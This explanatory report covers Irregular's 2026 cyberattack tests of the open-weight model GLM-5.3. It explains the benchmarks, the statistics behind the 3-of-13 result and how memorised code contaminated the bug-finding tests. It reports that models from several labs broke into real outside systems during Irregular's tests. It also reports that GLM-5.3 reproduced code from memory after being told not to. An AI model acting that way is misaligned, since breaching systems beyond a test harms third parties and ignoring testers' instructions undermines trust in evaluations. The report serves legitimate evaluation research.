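# The October 2026 cyberattack tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model

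## GLM-5.3, its tester and how cyberattack tests work

GLM-5.3 is a large language model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. In late October 2026, Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests AI models for security risks, reported on cyberattack tests it had run on the model. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks on computer networks at least once, the strongest performance Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model reached correct answers by repeatedly reproducing computer code from memory, although Irregular had explicitly told it not to.

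### Z.ai and the GLM models

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, a name some reports still use. The company released its first GLM language model in March 2021 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. These details come from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and says its market value rose from $7 billion at the listing to $65 billion in mid-July 2026.

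Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. It built these models to work as agents, which carry out long tasks step by step with little supervision. In *GLM-5* (2026), the company had the model run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scored it on its final bank balance. The ability to stay on course over many steps is useful in business software, and attackers need it too. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it said the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the downloadable version for two weeks of further safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

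### Irregular and its clients

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, who met through competitive debating, founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs. Lahav had been an AI researcher at IBM and Nevo a development manager at Google Research. The company runs controlled simulations in which AI models attack computer systems or are attacked themselves, and sells this work to AI developers and governments. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists $80 million in funding, evaluations that OpenAI cites in its own safety documents, a white paper written with Anthropic, and work with the UK government. By September 2026 the company had 50 employees and was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation, though the round was not yet final, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026).

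Irregular takes money from Z.ai's American rivals. In Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*, its founders said, "We have revenues coming from the largest labs in the world", with OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. Globes also counts Google and Meta among its customers. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), Nevo said that Irregular was also improving the defensive capabilities of its clients' models and helping to train them to be safer. It is less clear who paid for the GLM-5.3 tests, or whether anyone outside Irregular did, because AsiaOne names no sponsor.

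This tie is a reason for care, but the incentives it creates are mixed. Companies that sell access to their own models gain if customers come to see a free Chinese alternative as dangerous or unruly, but they gain less from a finding that it is catching up. A bigger practical problem is that Irregular keeps its attack scenarios private, so outsiders cannot rerun them. This makes other organisations' tests of the same model more useful, even when the tester, such as Anthropic, is itself a competitor of Z.ai.

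Irregular has also had a serious containment failure. In May 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real outside systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue, which OpenAI traced to a test environment with live internet access. Irregular accepted partial responsibility. The episode is evidence about how safely the firm runs its tests, but much weaker evidence about whether it scores them correctly.

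### Open models, safeguards and exploits

A language model consists largely of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, run it on their own computers and modify it. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their strongest models closed, while Chinese developers have favoured open-weight models, which users like for their low cost and adaptability.

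The difference matters most for safeguards against harmful requests. Some safeguards are trained into the model, so that it tends to refuse such requests. Others are separate programs that filter what goes in and out. The developer of a closed model controls both kinds, and can tighten them or cut off a customer. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the filters and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copy. CAISI therefore warns that people who host open-weight models themselves can get around the safeguards, even if those safeguards resist cleverly worded requests. Tests of whether an unmodified open-weight model refuses harmful requests measure only how easily someone can misuse it through prompts.

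A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone make software do something it should not. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities never get a working exploit, because it is usually much easier to make a program fail than to make it do what an attacker wants.

A language model on its own only produces text, so testers connect it to a harness, which is software that gives the model its task and tools and passes the results back. The harness might let the model read files, run commands and submit an answer for grading. It also sets limits, such as how many steps the model may take.

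### Finding a flaw: CyberGym

Testers have used three kinds of test on GLM-5.3. The simplest is CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find a known vulnerability in source code and show that it is real. For this test, Wang, Shi and colleagues (*CyberGym*, 2025) collected 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. All are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. The collection draws on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs to find bugs.

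In the standard version of the task, the model receives the unrepaired source code and a short description of the flaw, including its type and rough location. It then has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. It can try an input, see what the program does and revise. The work is demanding, and Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports.

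An automatic grader feeds the input to two versions of the program, one from before the repair and one from after it. The model passes if the old version stops with a memory error and the repaired version does not. Without the second condition, a model could pass by triggering a different flaw. The score is the percentage of vulnerabilities on which the model passes.

CyberGym has four levels of difficulty, which differ in how much information the model gets. At level 0 it gets only the source code. Level 1, the standard task, adds a report of the flaw. Level 2 adds a record of where the program failed when the flaw was triggered, and level 3 adds the repair. A high score at level 1 is therefore evidence that a model can follow up a report of a flaw. It is weaker evidence that the model would have noticed the flaw unprompted, which is what people often mean by AI "finding vulnerabilities".

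### Building an exploit: ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) starts roughly where CyberGym stops. It uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the component that runs JavaScript code in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. V8 is a hard target because its developers have added defences, including a sandbox that walls off the memory web pages can use. The benchmark leaves these defences on.

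For each vulnerability, the model receives a short description, the vulnerable source code and the patch that fixed it. It does not have to find the flaw, only to build the most powerful exploit it can. This is roughly what an attacker does when they study a security update to target people who have not installed it yet.

Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 points on five levels, which they number from 5 at the bottom to 1 at the top:

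| Level | What the submitted code achieves | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Runs the part of V8 that contains the flaw | 2 |
| 4 | Triggers the flaw, so that the vulnerable and repaired versions behave differently | 3 |
| 3 | Gains some control over memory inside the sandbox | 4 |
| 2 | Gets at memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| 1 | Takes control of what the program does next, up to running the attacker's own code | 2 |

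The grading software runs each submission against unmodified copies of V8, with no human or AI judge. For the upper three levels, it randomly changes certain values between rounds and gives a point only if the code works every time, so a model can't score by guessing or by printing the expected answer. Each attempt lasts at most 300 turns, and each turn consists of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. The model may submit any number of times and keeps any point it has earned.

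There is no single pass mark, and testers report the results in different ways. Lee and Brumley mainly count how many of the 41 vulnerabilities a model took to each level in the best of three attempts. The benchmark's public leaderboard also shows the average number of points out of 16, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). CAISI reports the percentage of all available points. Averages and percentages can be misleading because the three lower levels hold 9 of the 16 points. A model could therefore average 9 without ever getting outside the sandbox.

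The harness can also change the result. Lee and Brumley ran the models a second time with automatic reminders during the task, for example to submit partial work or to keep going. With the reminders, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached level 3 on 22 vulnerabilities instead of 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, and about three times as many of its attempts ended early because of technical failures. CAISI uses its own version of the harness with reminders on, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from a run without reminders.

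### Crossing a network: multi-stage scenarios

Real intrusions rarely end with one exploit. According to *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an attacker usually looks for services exposed to the internet, breaks into one, gathers information from there and then spreads to other machines on the internal network. A multi-stage scenario simulates such an attack on a test network, with each step depending on the one before.

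Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University, built an open collection of tests like these, including eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines in total. Many cannot be reached directly from outside, and some services have no flaws, so the model has to work out where to go next. A few networks include decoys and active defences.

CyScenarioBench is Irregular's private set of scenarios. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the scenarios draw on real incidents and require the model to choose a path of attack, coordinate dependent steps and recover when an approach fails. A model completes a scenario only if it reaches the final objective, such as obtaining particular data, which makes this a much coarser measure than ExploitBench's 16 points.

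### Why success in one test does not carry over

A pass in CyberGym shows that a model can make a program fail. Cheng and colleagues point out that this proves a flaw can be reached, but not that an attacker could do harm with it. ExploitBench illustrates this gap. In the runs without reminders, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 triggered the flaw in 24 of the 41 cases but never got outside the sandbox. It had the patch each time, so it lacked the skill to build an exploit rather than to find the flaw.

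Errors compound when a model moves from exploits to attacking whole networks. If an attack has ten independent steps and the model gets one try at each, with an 80% chance of success, it completes the attack only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). Real scenarios allow retries, which helps a model that notices its mistakes. But the model also has to remember what it has learned about the network and decide when to abandon a dead end, and neither CyberGym nor ExploitBench tests these skills on a network.

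Conversely, a model that completes a network attack scenario may be unable to write an exploit for a browser, because attackers often advance through a network with reused passwords. Completing a scenario is evidence of planning and persistence, and of whatever technical skills that particular network required.

Irregular had already seen one such mismatch in an earlier Z.ai model. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model did well on short, self-contained technical tasks, but often got through the opening stages of multi-stage scenarios and then could not continue the attack.

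## Irregular's 13 simulated attacks

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios from CyScenarioBench. The model reached the final objective at least once in three of them, succeeding where GLM-5.2 had stalled. It refused none of the tasks. Pogorelec reports that Irregular had not recorded a better result from an open-weight model.

Pogorelec and AsiaOne both covered Irregular's report on the test, and their accounts agree on the results. Neither says how many times the model tried each scenario, which harness it used or how many steps it could take. Any of these could change the score.

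### What Irregular tested

In the three completed scenarios, GLM-5.3 used an initial foothold in one application to reach protected services inside the network. It then set up other routes through the network and coordinated work across several machines, according to Pogorelec. It also wrote and repaired its own scripts and tools to get the target data.

Irregular used the official checkpoint, the weights Z.ai released, so the result does not depend on anyone removing the safeguards or retraining the model. Anyone who downloads the weights has the same model Irregular tested, but would still need a harness and a lot of hardware. By Irregular's count, GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. Someone with enough hardware could also build a better harness, allow more attempts or train the model further, so the score may understate what they could get the model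 to do.

GLM-5.3 accepted all 13 tasks, so where it fell short in the other ten scenarios, it was because it could not finish the attack under the test conditions, not because it refused. The lack of refusals is weaker evidence about the model's safeguards in general, which Anthropic tested directly, because a model's response to a request for an attack depends a good deal on how the request describes the purpose of the work. Neither press account gives Irregular's wording.

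GLM-5.3's three completions set a record for open-weight models, but the previous record may have been zero. GLM-5.2 had completed no scenarios, and neither account names the other open-weight models that Irregular has tested.

### How Irregular builds a scenario

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft, describes the method in four steps. The company's researchers first study a real cyberattack in depth. They then identify the decisions the attackers made and the constraints they faced. Next, they turn these into an attack tree, a branching diagram of the possible routes to an objective. Each step in the tree lists what the attacker must already have and the skills required. Finally, the researchers build a new simulated network around the tree.

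The tree makes the steps depend on one another. A password found on one machine may open only certain others, so a model that misses or forgets it can get stuck much later. The draft uses "orchestration" to mean the skill of managing all this. A model has to keep track of which machines it can reach and with what privileges, decide when to move on and when to explore further where it is, and avoid setting off the network's monitoring.

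Irregular divides the benchmark into three nested levels. At the lowest level, a model performs one isolated task, such as writing a piece of code. At the middle level, it follows a single branch of an attack tree, and at the highest, it faces a full campaign with several possible routes and incomplete information. The company records how models fail, for example by choosing the wrong branch, making a plan that leads to a dead end or acting on a network state that does not exist. The press accounts do not include such a breakdown for the ten scenarios that GLM-5.3 did not complete, which would show whether it usually failed at the start or just short of the objective.

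They also leave out how hard the scenarios were. Irregular has a scoring system for this, which Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* explains. It rates a scenario on the vulnerability research and exploit development it demands, and on four further abilities:

- gathering information about the target
- operational security, which includes staying undetected
- social engineering, or manipulating people into giving help or access
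- planning and coordinating the operation

Irregular argues that each ability can improve separately and needs its own score. GLM-5.3's result of 3 out of 13 weights all the scenarios equally. Ratings for each scenario would show whether the model completed the three easiest or some that require considerable skill in areas such as planning.

Irregular keeps the scenarios private and does not base them on published hacking competitions, so that a model cannot have learned the solutions in training. This matters especially for GLM-5.3, which drew on memorised code in Irregular's other tests. The protection is good but probably incomplete. A model may well have learned roughly how such attacks unfold from public accounts of the incidents behind the scenarios, though it would still have to navigate an unfamiliar network.

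### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Irregular assessed GLM-5.2 and found that it had considerable technical skill but struggled to sustain long efforts. It solved three of the company's short "Atomic Tasks" that required several steps of exploitation, low-level debugging and a change of approach after a first failure. In some of the tasks it did not solve, it still managed to run its own code on the target or reach an internal network. Irregular placed its overall ability in a similar range to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found it less reliable.

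GLM-5.2 fell behind the three American models on CyScenarioBench, where it never reached a final objective and they performed better from end to end. Irregular concluded that the main gap was in sustaining execution over long chains of dependent steps, not in the sophistication of the techniques. GLM-5.3's three completions are therefore progress on the weakness Irregular identified in GLM-5.2.

A change from none to three can make an improvement in skill look larger than it is. In the earlier example of a ten-step attack, raising the chance of success at each step from 80% to 90% increases the chance of completing the whole attack from about 11% to about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). GLM-5.2 tended to get through the early stages and then stop, as one would expect of a model somewhat less reliable than these scenarios require. A moderate improvement could have been enough for GLM-5.3 to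 get past that point in a few of them.

Chance could also account for part of the difference. Three scenarios separate the two models. If the models were equally capable and each of those scenarios was as likely to go to one as to the other, all three would go to GLM-5.3 one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½), which is too likely to rule out on these numbers alone. This calculation assumes that both models faced the same 13 scenarios, but Irregular's summary of the GLM-5.2 test does not give the number of scenarios.

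Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* introduced its first set of scenarios, apparently the forerunner of CyScenarioBench, when no model the company had tested could solve any of them. According to Pogorelec, Irregular sees GLM-5.3's results as following a progression that began among closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

That account is hard to reconcile with one of the company's earlier results. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model specialised in programming, completed no scenarios, even though it had a web search tool and could make up to 1,000 tool calls per run. It often found a plausible way in, but then lost track of the attack over several stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption turned out to be wrong. Irregular judged it "materially similar" to GPT-5.2. The company had run the two models through different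 harnesses, which may explain part of the discrepancy, and it may have changed the scenarios since. Either way, the tests changed, so the progression doesn't support a precise trend line.

### The comparison with GPT-6 Astra

AsiaOne compares GLM-5.3's result with that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but notes that the tests were not identical. Astra's result appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on testing and safety that the company published with the model on September 3. OpenAI commissioned several outside and internal tests of Astra's hacking ability and concluded that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of its risk framework.

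Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the same count and adds some detail. It compares Astra with the previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Model | Scenarios completed at least once | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 10 | 27% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 of 13 | not given in the press accounts |

The set of scenarios changes between assessments. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol completed 7 of 11 scenarios, but its score in the later comparison with Astra was 6 of 10. Irregular may have dropped a scenario that Sol had completed, replaced several, or run the model again. GLM-5.3 faced 13 scenarios, at least three of which Astra did not face, and these could have been easier or harder than the rest.

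Astra still appears to rank above GLM-5.3 despite this uncertainty. If GLM-5.3's 13 scenarios included all ten of Astra's, it completed at most three of those ten, against Astra's nine. The two models could be close only if the sets overlapped much less and GLM-5.3's scenarios were much harder. That is possible, but nothing in the published material suggests it.

The conditions may have favoured Astra in other ways. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the assessment and thanked the company for supporting a deep evaluation, whereas the press accounts mention no involvement by Z.ai in the GLM-5.3 test. A developer's help with settings can improve a model's results, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between three and nine.

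Other testers' findings fit these results. In a simulated corporate network run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over the whole network, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The institute estimates that these attacks would take human experts several working days. Irregular's published results do not show that GLM-5.3 can succeed as consistently. They also do not show how long Z.ai will take to catch up, although the US government has estimated that the model is about four months behind leading American systems.

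### How much 13 scenarios can show

Thirteen and ten are both small numbers of tests. A confidence interval is one way to show how much uncertainty this leaves. If we treat each scenario as a random draw from a very large pool of similar ones, the interval gives the range of completion rates for the whole pool that are compatible with the result.

The simplest textbook formula works badly here. For nine successes in ten it gives a range of about 71% to 109%, and no model can complete 109% of its scenarios. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, avoids this problem. If p is the observed success rate, n the number of scenarios and z a constant equal to 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are:

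(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For GLM-5.3, p is 3/13 and n is 13. The interval is centered at about 29% and extends about 21 percentage points in each direction, from about 8% to 50%. For Astra, with 9 of 10, the interval runs from about 60% to 98%.

So even on this generous assumption, GLM-5.3's result is compatible with completing anywhere from one in twelve to one in two such scenarios. The two intervals do not overlap, which is some evidence that Astra's lead was not due to luck alone, if the two sets are similarly difficult.

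The assumption of random draws is false, however, because Irregular chose the incidents and built the scenarios itself. It could not have drawn them at random, because there is no defined pool of possible cyberattacks. The intervals therefore show how imprecise an estimate from ten or 13 results is, but not the range in which GLM-5.3's success rate against real networks lies. A set of scenarios based mainly on weakly defended small businesses would produce a different rate from a set based on banks, even if both sets were larger.

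### What "at least once" means

Under this measure, a model gets credit for a scenario if any of its attempts succeeds. The score therefore rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | Five attempts | Ten attempts |
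|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% |

A model that fails nine times out of ten would therefore probably get credit for a scenario if it had ten attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model may repeat the same mistake every time, and extra attempts then help less than the table suggests.

This makes the missing number of attempts a serious gap in the public record of the GLM-5.3 test. Suppose Irregular allowed five attempts at each scenario and the model had a 5% chance of success on every attempt. It would then have about a 23% chance of completing each scenario at least once, and would complete about three of the 13 on average. It could also have completed the same three scenarios every time and never come close on the other ten. The headline result would be the same whether the model was an unreliable attacker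 with some chance almost anywhere or a dependable one in a few kinds of network.

Some testers report an average success rate, which does not grow with the number of attempts in this way. The UK AI Security Institute does so for its short tasks, and GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest of them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Irregular published averages for Astra and Sol. Sol completed 60% of its scenarios at least once but succeeded in only 27% of attempts.

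If Irregular gave every scenario the same number of attempts, GLM-5.3's average success rate was at most 3 in 13, or 23%, which would require every attempt at the three completed scenarios to have succeeded. If the model completed each of the three just once in ten attempts, the average was about 2%. Sol's 27% is above even the maximum. With a single attempt at each of its ten scenarios, Astra would complete about six on average, twice as many as GLM-5.3 completed of its 13 over all its attempts. These figures still come from different sets of scenarios, but fewer attempts alone can't explain GLM-5.3's lower results.

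Counting the scenarios completed at least once is still useful because attackers do not need to succeed every time. A criminal group that can cheaply try the same kind of attack on hundreds of companies may do well with a success rate of 5%, and a tester who reported only that the model usually fails would miss this. The measure is less suitable for judging an attack on a single organisation, where an early failure may alert the defenders, who could then block the route that the next attempt needed.

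### What the simulations include and leave out

CyScenarioBench is more realistic in this respect than many tests of its kind. Irregular describes simulated networks with ordinary operating systems and applications, old software, careless settings and monitoring tools that react to the attacker. Some scenarios include simulated employees, some more alert to security than others, who may fall for a deceptive message. In others, the model has to get information from meeting recordings. The press accounts do not say which of these features appeared in the three scenarios that GLM-5.3 completed.

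In a company with a good security team, automatic monitoring is backed up by people who investigate alerts, disconnect machines and change passwords during an attack. Irregular mentions no human defenders in its description of the benchmark, and acknowledges that simulated environments cannot fully reproduce the complexity, defensive dynamics or human behaviour of real ones. Irregular also builds each network around an attack tree, so every scenario can be solved, whereas an attacker on a real network can spend days looking for a route that does not exist.

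Irregular's scores for avoiding detection raise a further doubt about how much stealth the scenarios demand. On its short evasion tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 53%, Sol 51% and Astra 52%. Yet GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios, while Astra completed nine of ten. The comparison is rough because the tasks and scenarios may have changed between assessments. But if evasion hardly improved while completions rose that much, the models probably didn't need better evasion to complete the scenarios. In its assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex, Irregular warned that the model's abilities carried over less well to operations where staying undetected matters most, and that the results did not measure "real-world attack effectiveness".

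Other omissions may lead the benchmark to underestimate the danger. It does not yet fully cover attacks in which several copies of a model work together, and Irregular says it has not thoroughly explored how a model's settings affect performance. Real attackers can also pick the weakest target and step in when the model gets stuck. Human help could matter a great deal for a model like GLM-5.2, which often got through the first stages alone.

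Irregular designed the benchmark partly with unskilled attackers in mind, since they might leave planning and troubleshooting to a model. AsiaOne also connects the GLM-5.3 results to the concern that AI lets people with less technical skill carry out sophisticated attacks. Someone using a model that can finish an attack alone needs less expertise. But neither press account describes a test with human participants. Measuring how much GLM-5.3 helps beginners would require comparing those who have the model with those who do not.

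The press accounts call the GLM-5.3 attacks controlled or simulated but do not describe how Irregular isolated the test. Isolation is a concern because Irregular had an earlier containment failure, which OpenAI attributed to a misconfigured test environment. For the Astra assessment, Irregular reported using sandboxed environments without public internet access. Internet access could affect the score as well as safety, since a model that can look things up has an advantage.

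Tests on real products would fill some of these gaps. Irregular has a separate suite, FrontierCyber, in which models attack current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, including some that required previously unknown vulnerabilities, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. GLM-5.2 solved none of the FrontierCyber challenges it attempted. Neither press account reports a FrontierCyber score for GLM-5.3.

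## Memorised code in Irregular's bug-finding tests

Irregular also tested how well GLM-5.3 finds vulnerabilities in source code. Its researchers inserted flaws into open-source code and had the model look for them. They then reviewed transcripts of the runs with the help of an AI agent. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result, according to Pogorelec. The remembered code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes supported a finding it had already reached.

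GLM-5.3 broke no rule by using memorised code, since Irregular banned that only in a separate set of tests. The problem is contamination, meaning that a model has seen material in training that gives away a test's answers. Irregular wanted to measure how well GLM-5.3 discovers vulnerabilities, but a model that remembers the original code may use that memory to reach the answer instead.

### How remembering a file can reveal a flaw

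Suppose a library publishes its lending program as open-source software. Each borrower's record has space for five loans, and before adding a new loan the program checks that the borrower has fewer than five. A tester changes "fewer than five" to "five or fewer". Someone with five books can now borrow a sixth, but their record has no space for it.

To find this flaw by analysis, a model would have to work out how many loans a record can hold, perhaps from another file, and recognise that the check comes before the new loan is added. A model that has memorised the original file only has to detect that the line has changed. It can then write a convincing explanation, because a flaw is much easier to explain once you know which line contains it.

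A remembered file can also mislead a model. A line may differ from the remembered version because programmers have since improved it, or because the model remembers it wrongly. A careful model would still check what the line does, and many runs probably mix recall with analysis.

Testers can stop a model from looking up the original code by disconnecting the test machine from the internet and deleting the project's version history, the record of earlier and later states of the code. Neither step removes code the model has memorised, because that memory is in the model's weights, which it needs to run. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) took both precautions for a set of programming tasks and also removed stray copies of later versions, but they point out that such controls do not erase code a model learned earlier.

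Keeping the answers secret is also not enough when a tester plants a flaw in public code, because the original file is in effect the answer key and may already be in a model's training data. Secrecy works when the answer is an expert's judgement. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can judge if known vulnerabilities are exploitable in a particular program, used private answers written by security experts and found no meaningful evidence that models had memorised them.

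### What the 80% does and does not show

Irregular's figure covers successful runs only. Without a matching figure for failed runs, it can't show whether recall made success more likely. Imagine 100 runs, of which 50 succeed, with recalled code in 40 of the successes. That 80% is compatible with very different situations:

| Failed runs with recalled code | Success rate with recalled code | Success rate without it |
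|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 of 50 | 80% | 20% |

The model succeeds equally often with and without recalled code in the first case, and four times as often with it in the second.

Even the second pattern would not prove that recall caused the successes. A model probably remembers famous projects best, but it has also read a lot about how they work, so it might do well on them anyway. Where the remembered code only supported an existing finding, the run could well have succeeded without it, although that support may have led the model to submit a correct suspicion it would otherwise have dropped.

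About a fifth of the successful runs showed no sign of help from memory, so recall is unlikely to explain all the successes. That share is rough, because reviewers reading the transcripts would miss cases where the model used remembered code without writing it out. They could also mistake a correct guess for a memory, since a model, like a good programmer, can often work out from the surrounding code what an altered line used to be.

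*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) met a similar difficulty. It labelled statements in which AI programming agents said they remembered a project's original code, including uncertain and failed attempts to recall it. It did not check whether the recalled code was correct, because it was hard to tell which version of the project an agent was recalling. Pogorelec does not report whether Irregular checked this in the bug-finding tests, or how many runs it examined. But the word-for-word copying in Irregular's separate tests suggests that some of the recall was real.

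### How much code GLM-5.3 remembers

Cuadron and Gupta tested GLM-5.3's memory directly and found very little recall. They took passages from code changes in 140 public Python projects, gave each model the first 40% of a passage and had it write the rest. They counted a continuation as near-verbatim if its similarity to the original scored at least 0.9. GLM-5.3 produced near-verbatim continuations for 3 of 395 passages (0.8%), compared with 1.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 78 of 407 (19.2%) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

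This result can be consistent with the 80% because the two tests use memory differently. Cuadron and Gupta's models had to write out a passage after seeing only its beginning. A model searching for a planted flaw can read nearly all of the original code and needs to notice only the part that has changed. Similarly, many people can notice a wrong word in a familiar song without being able to recite the verse. Irregular may also have used better-known projects.

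Cuadron and Gupta then checked whether models did better on the projects they had memorised. Each model had to complete chains of 20 programming requests. Opus 5.5 completed 4.6 percentage points fewer chains on memorised projects than on the rest, with a 95% interval from 17.6 points fewer to 7.9 points more. Memorisation gave it no measurable advantage, though the interval includes a modest one. GLM-5.3 reproduced too little code for the same comparison.

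That is only weak reassurance about Irregular's test, because a model can find a planted flaw by remembering a single line. The programming requests were mostly to add or change features, where one remembered passage would help with only a small part of the work.

Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code in this way, but Pogorelec gives no comparable percentage for them. If some closed models remember much more code, as Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest, removing the effect of contamination could lower their scores more than GLM-5.3's. The 80% figure alone therefore doesn't show whether contamination raises GLM-5.3's scores more than its rivals'.

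### Measuring the effect

Testers could measure the effect most directly by planting the same flaws in code that was not in the model's training data. They could use a company's private code, write new programs, or rewrite a public project so that it behaves the same but looks different.

Rostami, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried rewriting in *AttackonCTF*, using 50 flaws that the organisers of HackTheSilicon, a hardware security competition, had planted in an open-source chip design. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both older than GLM-5.3. In one version of the test, the model received a list of the differences between the altered design and the original. In another, it received the altered design with passages retrieved from the original and descriptions of common weaknesses.

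Rostami and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the code around the flaws. It renamed things, rearranged the logic and added harmless differences, while a separate program checked that the design still behaved the same way. These were the results with the original code and after a full rewrite:

| What the model received | Planted flaws found | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| List of differences | 83.3%, then 54.3% | 67.2%, then 15.5% |
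| Altered design and retrieved passages | 77.1%, then 48.9% | 69.2%, then 15.3% |

The fall in the share of correct reports is the more striking result. If each flaw found produced one correct report, the model with the list of differences went from about 62 reports to about 175, although the design had only 50 planted flaws. It seems to have treated many harmless differences as vulnerabilities. Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly comparing text rather than analysing security.

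Their experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Rewriting can make code harder to analyse even for someone who has never seen the original, and one of their techniques obscured or scattered clues to the flaw. They also did not test the models without access to the original. They gave their models the original code, whereas GLM-5.3 had to recall it, which is less reliable. The study is good evidence that comparing code with the original can greatly raise scores on planted flaws, but it doesn't show how much recall raised GLM-5.3's scores.

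A fairer comparison would rewrite both familiar and unfamiliar code in the same way. Suppose a model finds 60% of the flaws in a public project but only 35% after a rewrite, while its score on a private project falls from 40% to 30%. Rewriting alone then lowers the score by about 10 percentage points, so the other 15 points of the fall in the public project would be a reasonable estimate of how much familiarity helped. The two sets of flaws would have to be similar, and large enough to rule out chance.

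In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured a more direct form of contamination. They trained the code model CodeT5+ to recognise vulnerable code in three public datasets, then trained more copies with some of the test data mixed into the training data. Adding 20% of the test data raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flaws found with the share of warnings that are correct. The score rose almost in proportion to the amount of test data added.

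In that experiment, the leaked examples included their labels, so the model learned which pieces of code were vulnerable. GLM-5.3's advantage in Irregular's test came instead from having memorised the code as it was before the tester added the flaw. The size of the gain in the experiment therefore cannot be used to estimate GLM-5.3's gain.

Some evidence also suggests that contamination can be smaller than expected. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the first halves of 100 functions from a public collection of real vulnerabilities. No model reproduced any of the second halves, even loosely. In *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for simulated break-ins, models had no consistent or substantial advantage on tasks based on vulnerabilities made public before their training data ended. But the tasks included information about the vulnerabilities, so models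 had less to gain from memory.

### Remedies and their limits

Irregular's researchers said that tests using open-source code must allow for the possibility that a model already knows the code. Developers use such code both when a model first learns to predict text and later, in post-training, when they often reward it for completing tasks.

The usual remedy is to test on material from after the training cutoff. *JavaVulBench* (2026), which tests how well models detect vulnerabilities in Java code, has users report one score for all vulnerabilities and another for those published after the cutoff. If the second score is much lower, memory is a likely reason, although the newer vulnerabilities may simply be harder.

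When a tester plants a flaw in existing code, the date of the code matters more than the date of the flaw. The model may have memorised a file from 2015 even if the tester adds the flaw today. Code that is recent enough can be scarce. Cuadron and Gupta compared their 4,404 distinct programming requests with the cutoff dates they had for the models, and only one request was newer than the earliest cutoff.

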